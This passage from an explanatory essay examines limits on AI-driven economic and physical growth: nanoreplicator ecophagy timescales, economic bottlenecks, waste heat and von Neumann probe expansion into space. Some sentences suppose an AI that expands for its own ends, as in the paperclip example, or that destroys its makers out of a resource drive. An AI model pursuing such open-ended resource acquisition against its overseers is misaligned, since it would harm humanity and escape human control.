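| One replicator multiplies until it has used all the carbon in living things | Copying time of 100 seconds | About 2 hours |
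| Replicators drift around the world from one release site | Wind speed | About a month |
| Replicators consume the biosphere and warm the Earth by about 4°C | Waste heat | About 20 months |
| Airborne replicators block out the Sun | Sunlight and carbon dioxide | 2 days |
| The same replicators use up the carbon in the air | Shade from other replicators | Another 72 days |
| Rock-eating replicators match the mass of all living things | Sunlight | 2.6 years |

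The two-hour figure describes exponential growth with no obstacles. Wind would slow the spread from a single site, but releasing replicators at many sites could avoid most of that delay. Chemical shortages might matter more. Some of Drexler's designs contain much more sulphur than living things or rocks do, and collecting it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Heat is the tightest limit on consuming the biosphere. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules. Since each doubling makes as much new material as all the earlier ones combined, the last few release nearly all the heat, and the replicators have to slow down to avoid overheating their surroundings. The 20 months appear to cover only the final doubling. By the rule Freitas uses elsewhere in the paper, the earlier heat-limited doublings would take about another 20 months in total. If the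 replicators let the average surface temperature reach 27°C, the heat-limited phase would last about seven months.

These limits assume that the replicators have to convert the biomass and can't work in great heat. McCluskey questions both assumptions. Replicators could begin with chemistry that works at moderate temperatures and switch to other methods as it got hotter, or carry heat away to areas they had already consumed. They could also cut living things into pieces without converting most of the material. Freitas's calculation therefore estimates a limit on how fast replicators could turn the biosphere into copies of themselves, but they might destroy it sooner.

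*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* cites Freitas for the claim that airborne machines could darken the sky within three days while eating the whole biosphere. This combines two different results. The airborne replicators take their carbon from the air rather than from living things, and the two-day figure covers only the darkening of the sky. Plants would die without sunlight, but that would take longer.

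*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* reasonably criticizes one of Freitas's assumptions. Freitas assumed that a single broken bond would disable an airborne replicator, so he gave each one a graphite shield against ultraviolet light, which makes up about 99% of its mass. Yudkowsky and Soares think that assumption is false. By Freitas's formula, a replicator could copy itself in about 10 minutes without the shield, compared with 46 minutes with it. They suggest that replicators might consume the biosphere in three hours to thirty days. However, if the process released 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, finishing within a month would bring the Earth's surface to roughly the boiling point of water, and finishing in three hours would require chemistry that released a few hundred times less heat. Drexler thinks such chemistry may be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could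 achieve it.

Freitas was fairly optimistic about defence if people prepared for it. Fast replicators would be detectable by their heat, and slow ones would leave time to respond. Airborne replicators would be the hardest to catch, because they would go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking all of it in only about three and a half hours. More sensitive dust monitors could give an earlier warning.

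Industrial nanotechnology could use replicators that can't survive in the wild. Freitas and Merkle describe Drexler's 2004 proposal for systems that can copy themselves only with outside help, because they lack some essential ability. For instance, a factory might need a chemical that doesn't occur in nature. It could still multiply quickly, but only while someone supplied the chemical.

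## The view that bottlenecks would keep growth slow

Many economists who expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth accept that AI will improve quickly. They argue that an economy needs many things at once, so making some of them almost free helps little while the rest stay scarce.

### A century and a half of steady growth

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of recent work by the economist Charles Jones. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity hasn't risen in proportion. Syverson (2026)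 reports in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of 1995–2004.

All those inventions still needed workers to use them, so the record is weak evidence about an economy that could build its own workers. It is better evidence about the next few years, when people will still do most jobs.

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has one of the lowest estimates of AI's economic effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu expects only about 5% of tasks to be profitable to automate in the near term. He estimates that over a decade AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by about 0.55%, and GDP by 1% to 1.5%.

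The formula behind this estimate multiplies the share of work that AI takes over by the saving on that work, so its accuracy depends on those two guesses. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put different inputs into the same formula. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give a gain in productivity growth of about 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.1 for Acemoglu's, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

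Acemoglu agrees that much larger gains are possible, but only with "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all the work people do). In June 2026 he doubted that such systems were near. Other economists' arguments no longer depend on that doubt. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but still call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4–5%, at least twice the historical rate, and make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

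### Weak links

Economists call a part whose failure can ruin the whole a weak link. An example is the rubber seal that stiffened in the cold and leaked in 1986, causing the space shuttle Challenger to explode. Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built the most detailed model of how weak links would affect growth.

In their model, output depends on many tasks, all of them essential. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0, the tasks combine in fixed proportions, as wheels and frames do in bicycles. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines then do some tasks for nothing and in unlimited amounts, and those tasks used to account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

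(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

provided nothing else changes.

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by only 0.9%. Work that people could do remotely at a computer accounts for perhaps a third, and making all of it free would give a one-time increase in output of about 19%. This result depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ were 0.75, making remote work free would more than triple output.

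In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines also take over tasks gradually, including research tasks, so each step speeds up later ones. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. In that case, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

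These figures come from a preliminary draft and depend on an unusual measurement. To find out how much work machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how much of each task machines did in successive years. They conclude that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

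The model's more important result for the dispute with Binder is that growth explodes once machines can do everything, for much the same reason as in his calculation. Weak links therefore explain why growth could stay slow on the way to full automation, but they don't imply that a fully automated economy would grow slowly.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each group takes these links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation to come earlier than even Jones's fastest scenario allows.

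### If one task in twenty still needs people

If machines could do 95% of tasks and people had to do the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold by Jones and Tonetti's formula. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of these remaining tasks include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

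If machines took over nineteen of twenty tasks, Binder thinks production could grow 20-fold before the shortage of workers mattered, because the people freed could move to the twentieth task. Jones and Tonetti's formula keeps the number of people on the remaining tasks fixed. The table shows how much output rises with and without people moving, if they start out evenly spread across all tasks and machines become unlimited.

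| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Freed workers don't move | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No gain | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's figure is thus the most cautious one in the right-hand column. But workers have to be able to change jobs. An office worker could learn to help in a kindergarten fairly quickly, but would need years to become an electrician or a chip engineer. If the last tasks need rare skills, the middle column is the better guide until people have retrained.

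A 20-fold rise is a little over four doublings, so a fast-growing machine economy might reach this ceiling in about five years. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. This is a guess, though automating those tasks would be enormously profitable. Many of them also don't affect how fast machines can multiply. For example, expanding a steelworks requires someone to do the wiring, but it doesn't depend on automating kindergarten teaching.

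Both sides could be right, because economists forecast GDP while Binder forecasts physical output. Statisticians weight each industry's growth by its share of spending, and goods that become very cheap often lose share. If manufactured goods fell to 5% of spending, a country could double its output of them in a year, including drones, and add only about 5 percentage points to GDP growth.

AI could be dangerous even if GDP grew slowly. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its risks forward, because someone could do great harm by using AI to damage a single link, such as the financial system.

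### Advanced chips

Every robot and AI worker needs chips. Factories print the most advanced ones with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of these machines. It sells a few dozen a year, and they contain mirrors and lasers that very few companies can make. If production of advanced chips doubled every year and each machine printed no more than it does now, the world would need 16 times as many machines after four years.

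Binder doubts that this would slow growth much. Chips make up a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. Builders could therefore afford to start chip factories early and build more than they expected to need. They could also use older designs, which factories can print without extreme ultraviolet light, although the chips would need more electricity for the same work.

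But lithography machines may be so specialised that the input-output tables would not show a shortage of them, and Binder has not examined their supply chain in detail. Extra spending would shorten the wait for the machines only if ASML and its suppliers could expand, or if other firms could learn to make the same parts.

Chips could delay the first few doublings by years. They seem less likely to limit growth permanently, because silicon is abundant and capable AI could help supply the scarce expertise.

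### Ores and oil

Miners dug up the best copper ore first. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so an economy twice the size would need roughly as much again. Binder estimates that ore grades would fall to 0.25% once the economy was five times its present size and to 0.15% at ten times. Mining a tonne of copper would then take two to a little over three times as much equipment as now.

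The trend toward lower-grade copper ore can't continue much further. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy ten times the present size would contain 8 billion tonnes of copper if it used the metal as intensively as today's does. Geologists estimate that all deposits, including undiscovered ones, contain 5 to 6 billion tonnes.

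Such an economy would need a substitute for copper, and aluminium could replace it in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one carrying the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium also makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. Iron, which a robot economy would need in the largest amounts, would take at most 1.4 times as much equipment to mine at ten times the present scale. Binder concludes that poorer metal ores would lower a growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02.

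Oil would run short much sooner. Companies could still recover about 1,500 billion barrels, roughly as much as the world has already used. Binder estimates that a third of past consumption, or about 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. Quadrupling the economy means adding three times the existing capital, which would take all 1,500 billion barrels.

That sum leaves out the oil that vehicles and chemical plants would use in the meantime. Binder's fuller estimate is 700 to 1,000 billion barrels for each addition the size of the present economy. On those figures, the oil would run out when the economy reached two and a half to three times its present size, after fewer than two doublings.

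Natural gas could support about eight to ten times the present capital stock, and coal even more, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate. The alternative is to electrify while the economy grows. Binder expects that, at today's costs, this would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

### Slow adoption

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large effects. They distinguish between invention, which produces new AI methods, innovation, which turns those methods into products, and adoption, when people and organisations decide to use them. Each has its own speed limits, so rapid progress in laboratories may take a long time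 to affect economic output.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still held this view in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they write that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such limits as fixed, and they want researchers to look for ways to make testing faster. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself.

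AI adoption may already be raising productivity. The Decoder reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson put American productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He argues that a major new technology lowers measured productivity at first, while firms retrain staff and reorganise, and raises it later. One good year is weak evidence for this, and productivity grew about as fast between 1995 and 2004, without today's AI.

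Binder replies that slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion by some years but not prevent it. Firms had to redesign their factories around electric motors, whereas an AI that could do a person's job would be more like a skilled new employee. People have also adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet.

A stronger reply is that fast growth doesn't require everyone to adopt AI. In Binder's simpler model of the transition, a separate automated sector that starts with 0.1% of national output doubles the whole economy in about twelve years. Cautious hospitals and law firms would hardly slow that sector down, but it would still need land, grid connections and permission to build, which governments could refuse.

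The model also assumes that somebody wants to build such a sector. According to a note on a forum copy of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. This objection is fair, because input-output tables record what industries need, not what investors or governments would choose.

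### Who would buy the output

Binder's economy produces mostly machines, materials and buildings, which other factories buy. But investors normally build factories to eventually sell something to people. If robots took over most jobs, many people would lose the wages they now spend, and even rich people can use only a limited number of cars.

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double at least three times before meeting that demand, and more if people also wanted custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. Whether people could pay for all this would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them. technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* questions whether people need explosive growth, and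 suggests that software might have to create the wants that kept it going.

After that, continued growth would need buyers whose wants have no obvious limit, such as two governments in an arms race. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible would not need customers, because it would want the paperclips itself. Weak demand could therefore stop growth in an economy that served consumers, but it would not stop an AI expanding for its own purposes.

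### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. technosphere.blog argues that the thermodynamics of computing rules out explosive growth, since real computers always give off heat and more efficient ones lead people to compute more. But it gives no figures, and a rough calculation shows that the limit still leaves room for much growth.

People use energy at a rate of 18 to 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. The Earth reflects around 30% of that and absorbs the rest, about 120,000 terawatts. Six doublings from 19 terawatts would bring human energy use to about 1,200 terawatts, or 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

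Spread over the Earth's surface, 1,200 terawatts comes to about 2.4 watts per square metre. If nothing else changed, the planet would have to warm by about 0.7°C to radiate the extra heat into space. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3°C. At that ratio, 2.4 watts per square metre would cause about 1.8°C of warming, in addition to any from greenhouse gases.

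| Doublings of energy use | Human heat, in terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.016% | 0.03°C |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1% | 1.8°C |
| 7 | 2,400 | 2% | 3.6°C |
| 8 | 4,900 | 4% | 7.3°C |

The last row is very approximate, since the climate might respond differently in a world that hot. If energy use grew in proportion to production, six doublings would take about 140 years at a growth rate of 0.03 a year and six years at 0.69. The oceans warm slowly, so at the faster rate the economy could pass a dangerous level of energy use well before most of the warming appeared.

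This calculation applies to energy that would otherwise have stayed in uranium, hydrogen or coal. Fission and fusion power stations that drive steam turbines turn about a third of their heat into electricity. Each watt of electricity therefore adds about three watts of heat to the Earth, two at the power station and one where people use the electricity.

Solar power adds less heat because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat in a factory or data centre instead. The extra heat comes from light that the dark panel absorbs but the ground would have reflected.

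How much this matters depends on how much sunlight the ground reflects. Suppose a square metre receives an average of 250 watts of sunlight, and a panel covering it reflects 7% and turns 20% into electricity, or 50 watts. If the panel replaces dark vegetation that reflects 12%, it absorbs about 12 watts more than the vegetation did, or a quarter of a watt per watt of electricity. In a bright desert that reflects 35%, it absorbs 70 watts more than the bare ground did, or 1.4 per watt of electricity. Even there, solar power adds less than half as much heat per watt of electricity as nuclear power.

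Nuclear stations that released 1,200 terawatts of heat would supply about 400 terawatts of electricity. Solar panels like these would have to cover 8 million square kilometres, nearly the area of the Sahara, to supply the same amount. After four more doublings, the panels would cover most of the land on Earth. Solar power therefore allows more growth, but space replaces heat as the main limit.

### How to tell whether a bottleneck is binding

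The world's stock of robots is still growing slowly. Forethought reported in 2025 that it had taken six years to double, which is growth of about 12% a year. Factories install a little over half a million industrial robots a year, most of them for a narrow set of movements. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, but in the spring of 2026 Binder put the cost of full-sized ones in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

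The combined computing power of AI chips has grown much faster, more than doubling each year in the first half of the 2020s, partly because newer chips were more powerful. Better designs don't require more lithography machines, so this growth isn't evidence that the supply of those machines could expand as quickly.

Power stations may be a tighter limit than data centres because they can take longer to build. A data centre usually takes one to three years, although the company xAI had its first large data centre in Memphis running 122 days after work began in 2024, starting with an existing factory building. A gas-fired power station can take several years, including the wait for turbines, and the Flamanville 3 reactor in France took 17 years from the start of construction to its connection to the grid in 2024.

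A bottleneck is binding if buyers keep offering more for something and producers still can't supply much more of it. Price alone is a poor guide, because most prices rise at the start of a boom. The table gives a more specific sign for each bottleneck.

| Bottleneck | Delay or ceiling | Sign that it is binding |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only people can do | Ceiling, for as long as such tasks remain | Pay for those tasks soars while machines stand idle |
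| Advanced chips | Delay | Waits for lithography machines lengthen even after ASML and its suppliers expand |
| Ores | Delay | Mining rises well above its present share of about 1% of output |
| Oil | Delay | Oil prices keep rising because electric machines replace engines too slowly |
| Adoption | Delay | Robots pay for themselves within months at some firms, but similar firms don't buy them |
| Demand | Ceiling, if production serves only consumers | Factories stand idle although they have enough workers, power and materials |
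| Waste heat | Ceiling for growth on Earth | Human heat approaches 1% of absorbed sunlight |

Bottlenecks from human tasks can also be measured earlier, by the share of the work of building and equipping a new factory that machines do without people. If people must do the rest, and tasks combine in fixed proportions, a fixed workforce can build up to five times as many factories when machines do 80% of the work as when they do none. At 95% it can build up to 20 times as many, and at 99% up to 100 times. Moving from 98% to 99% doubles the limit, as does moving from 80% to 90%, so steady progress in automation could have little effect on growth for years and then a very large one.

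## The view that expansion would continue into space

On Earth, waste heat and a shortage of land would probably stop energy use from growing after six to ten doublings. The Sun, however, emits about two billion times the power that reaches the Earth, and the other planets together have nearly 450 times the Earth's mass. A system seeking more energy or matter than the Earth could supply would therefore have a reason to expand into space. If energy use doubled every year from today's 19 terawatts, it would match the Sun's whole output in about 44 years.

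*Eternity in six hours*, by the Oxford researchers Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), is a calculation of how an expansion on this scale might go. They were writing about aliens rather than AI. If people could one day send machines to other galaxies, alien civilisations could have done so long ago, which makes it more puzzling that we see no sign of them. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task a person can perform. The second assumption is close to the one behind Binder's robot economy, and the calculation would apply equally to an AI that controlled the machines.

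### Taking Mercury apart

The plan begins with a Dyson swarm, which is many solar collectors in orbit that together capture much of a star's output. Mercury would supply the material, since it is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Mirrors can be far thinner, so plenty of material would be left for struts.

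In a scenario by Armstrong and Sandberg, machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power mines and electromagnetic launchers, which fling material into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, and that turning the material into working collectors takes five years. On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart completely in 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years.

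A simplified version shows where that speed comes from. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and delivers 3. A tenth of this output, 300 megawatts, lifts about a million tonnes of material a year at 9 megajoules per kilogram. Half of that material is usable, enough for about 134 square kilometres of new collectors. But the five-year wait cuts the growth rate from 134 a year to just under 1, according to the formula for construction lags, g = a × e^(−gL), with a set to 134 and L to 5. That is about the same as the lower end of Binder's range for factories on Earth.

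| Change to the assumptions | Growth rate per year | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 36 years |
| Each collector supports a tenth as much mining | 0.62 | 59 years |
| Processing takes ten years instead of five | 0.55 | 63 years |

The simplified version is a little slower than the original, but it supports the claim that the details matter less than whether the cycle works at all, since even a tenfold error adds only a couple of decades.

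Heat is a more serious problem. Under these assumptions, the machines use 90 megajoules for every kilogram they lift, and 81 of those go into processing or are wasted. Boiling away a kilogram of iron takes only about 8 megajoules. Mercury's surface couldn't radiate so much heat in a few years, so most of the processing would have to happen in orbit, and the launchers would have to be very efficient. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the planet's core as a worry but don't calculate how much it would slow the work.

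### Six hours of sunlight

The finished swarm would power the launch of von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg put the mass of the part that does the copying at 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They base this on living things, since an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into an oak tree. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a much more conservative design that Freitas published in 1980.

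Almost all the rest of the probe is fuel for slowing down. Launchers near the Sun would provide the initial speed, so the probe needs no fuel for that. But a rocket has to slow down its unburned fuel as well as its payload, so the fuel needed rises very steeply with speed.

| Rocket used for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the launch energy | Same, with a 500-tonne payload |
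|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion probe. At 80% of light speed, the 15-tonne probe has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ joules. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes about 1.5 billion probes and 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The launchers waste half the energy they receive and the swarm delivers a third of the sunlight, so the Sun has to give off six times as much, or 8.2 × 10³⁰ joules. At 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, that takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

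The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a probe sent towards a sufficiently distant galaxy will never arrive. This limits reachable galaxies to those within about 4, 7.6 and 13 billion light years, measured at today's distances. Multiplying the volumes within those distances by the density of galaxies gives galaxy counts about 10% lower than the published ones, probably because the paper prints rounded inputs.

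Collecting the energy would take six hours, but the launch itself would almost certainly take longer. To send 1.5 billion probes in six hours, the launchers would have to fire 70,000 a second. If a probe could withstand an acceleration of 10,000 times Earth's gravity, roughly what guided artillery shells survive, it would need a barrel four times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to reach 80% of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest using lasers or particle beams to avoid long barrels. Spreading the launches over a thousand years would make little difference to a journey lasting millions of years.

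### Why growth stops being exponential

Factories can multiply exponentially while they have material and energy close at hand. Once the swarm captures most of the Sun's light, further growth in energy has to come mainly from other stars, and no probe can reach them faster than light. If a frontier moves outwards at a constant speed v, then after t years it encloses a volume of

V = (4/3)π(vt)³.

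The volume of space reached grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate is 3/t. A hundred years after the first launch, that is 3% a year, the same rate as a healthy modern economy. After a thousand years it is 0.3%, and the volume takes about 260 years to double.

The speed of light would prevent the number of occupied stars from doubling every year for long. Starting from the Sun alone, annual doubling would pass the Milky Way's 250 billion stars in 38 years. By then, probes travelling at the speed of light could have reached at most the thousand or so stars within 38 light years of the Sun.

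Even cubic growth is an upper limit. The Milky Way is a fairly flat disc, so once the frontier reaches its upper and lower faces, the number of stars inside the frontier grows only with the square of time. The expansion of the universe eventually stops the frontier from reaching new galaxies. Short doubling times could therefore describe growth within the solar system for several decades, but they are almost no guide to how fast it could go after that.

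### Whether the probes would work

Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. To make sure that one probe survives, someone has to launch

R = e^(dAρ)

probes, where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For the most distant galaxies this comes to 31, which they round up to 40. Because the formula is exponential, ten times as much dust would raise the number to about 700 trillion. They conclude that reaching beyond our local group of galaxies would then become problematic. Their own formula is kinder than that, since galaxies a tenth as far away would still need only about 31 probes each, and there are around four million of those.

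The probe's shape looks like a bigger difficulty. The calculation assumes that a probe can fold up until its front has an area of one square centimetre, but at the density of steel, a 15-tonne fusion probe that thin would be 19 kilometres long. The formula gives an absurdly large number of launches for a probe with a front of one square metre, so in practice that probe would need a shield. The paper mentions shields but leaves them out of the design, and any shield the probe kept would add to the mass it must slow down.

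The rocket's efficiency matters just as much. If the fission rocket turned half as much of its fuel into energy as the paper assumes, delivering the same 30 grams would take a launch mass of almost 10,000 tonnes instead of about 31 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a probe might instead brake against the magnetic field of the galaxy it was entering. This would require much less fuel, but nobody has tried it at such speeds.

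A probe also has to work after a very long journey. At 80% of light speed, reaching Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes about three million years. The two Voyager spacecraft have lasted more than 45 years, with frequent help from engineers on Earth. A dormant probe has fewer moving parts to wear out, but its fuel may not keep. The paper's fusion rocket burns tritium, half of which decays every 12 years. Helium-3 could replace it, since it is stable and provides about as much energy. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a fission probe sent a billion light years at half the speed of light would arrive with less than a fifth of its fuel. It would have to carry a longer-lived material and make its fuel from that.

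Copying errors could build up if each probe travelled only to the next star, copied itself and sent the copies on. Crossing 50,000 light years in hops of ten light years takes 5,000 generations. If each copy had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful error, more than 99% of the lines of descent would have at least one. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan avoids most of this buildup by sending a probe directly to every galaxy, and from there directly to every star, so that two or three generations of probes are enough.

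That count leaves out the copying at each stop. To grow from 30 grams to half the mass of Mercury, the machinery has to double about 82 times. Errors at this stage are easier to control, because the machines can compare their blueprints with one another and with the original that arrived. The machinery would still have to check itself well, and no one has yet built a self-replicating machine that could be used to test this.

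Most of these problems shrink at lower speeds. At a tenth of light speed, the paper's fission rocket could carry even a 500-tonne payload with a launch mass of only about 6,300 tonnes. It would reach the nearest star in a little over 40 years, and successive generations of probes could cross the Milky Way in one or two million years, plus the time they spent building. The case for expansion within our galaxy is therefore much stronger than the case for reaching billions of others, and the case for expansion within the solar system is stronger still because it needs no fast probes.

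### What the silence of the sky tells us

If such an expansion is possible, another civilization might have started one already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, the number is 388 million. Because many planets are older than the Earth, Armstrong and Sandberg find the absence of visible expansion much more puzzling than if aliens could come only from the Milky Way.

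The absence of visible aliens could mean that technological civilisations are extremely rare, that they die out early, that they choose not to expand, or that expansion is harder than it looks. Such civilisations might also exist but be hard to see. As Armstrong and Sandberg point out, we would probably miss a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy, and a civilisation that wanted to hide could do so fairly easily. An explanation based on choice has to apply to nearly everyone, because a single group that wanted to expand would be enough to start an expansion.

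Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that we should expect an empty sky if aliens expand very fast. Their "grabby" civilisations spread at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. The model's three parameters are how often such civilisations appear, how fast they spread, and how many unlikely steps evolution has to complete first. If they spread slowly, their light would reach us long before they did, and we would see large altered regions in the sky. If they spread at more than about three-quarters of light speed, they arrive soon after their light does, so in most places where they would be visible, they have already prevented observers from arising. On this model, they now control 40–50% of the universe, and we would meet them in roughly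 200 million to 2 billion years.

The evidence that grabby civilisations exist is indirect. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so if life can arise around them, most civilisations should appear much later than ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by supposing that the universe will soon be full, leaving no room for latecomers. If planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, our early arrival needs much less explanation. Hanson and colleagues also conclude that grabby civilisations must expand at high speed if they exist, but this isn't evidence that anyone can build such fast probes.

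The absence of any sign of alien civilisations is weak evidence for or against the claim that AI would expand into space. It counts somewhat against the idea that expanding AIs are common in the universe. But if no civilisation near enough to matter has ever built an advanced AI, we can't infer from this absence what such an AI would do. The idea that AIs destroy their makers doesn't easily explain the absence either, because an AI with a strong resource drive would go on to expand at least as visibly as its makers would have.

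### What exists in late 2026

Companies have begun putting AI hardware into orbit on a very small scale. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its AI chips. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so the satellite depends on radiators. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*, reports that the chips can run for only 15 minutes before they have to cool down.

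In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, a system it later named Starmind. In the application, quoted in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX called this a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the power of its star. The FCC gave permission on 25 November. According to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026), the company must launch its first satellite by November 2033, half of them by 2038 and all of them by 2040.

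SpaceX's million-satellite constellation would be a small first step. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the satellites would be 70 to 75 metres in size. Even if each were a solid square of solar panels 75 metres wide, a million of them would catch less than 8 terawatts of sunlight. The system would have to double about 45 more times to capture the Sun's full output.

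SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. The company, however, warned investors that computing in orbit was unproven and might never be profitable, according to Satellite Today's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026). Launch prices have fallen by about 95% since 2008, to an estimated $1,000 per kilogram. At that price, sending a square kilometre of the collectors in the Mercury plan into low Earth orbit would cost about $4 billion, and taking them on to Mercury would cost much more. A large company could perhaps afford the first panels, but nobody can buy the automated mine and factory needed to make more.

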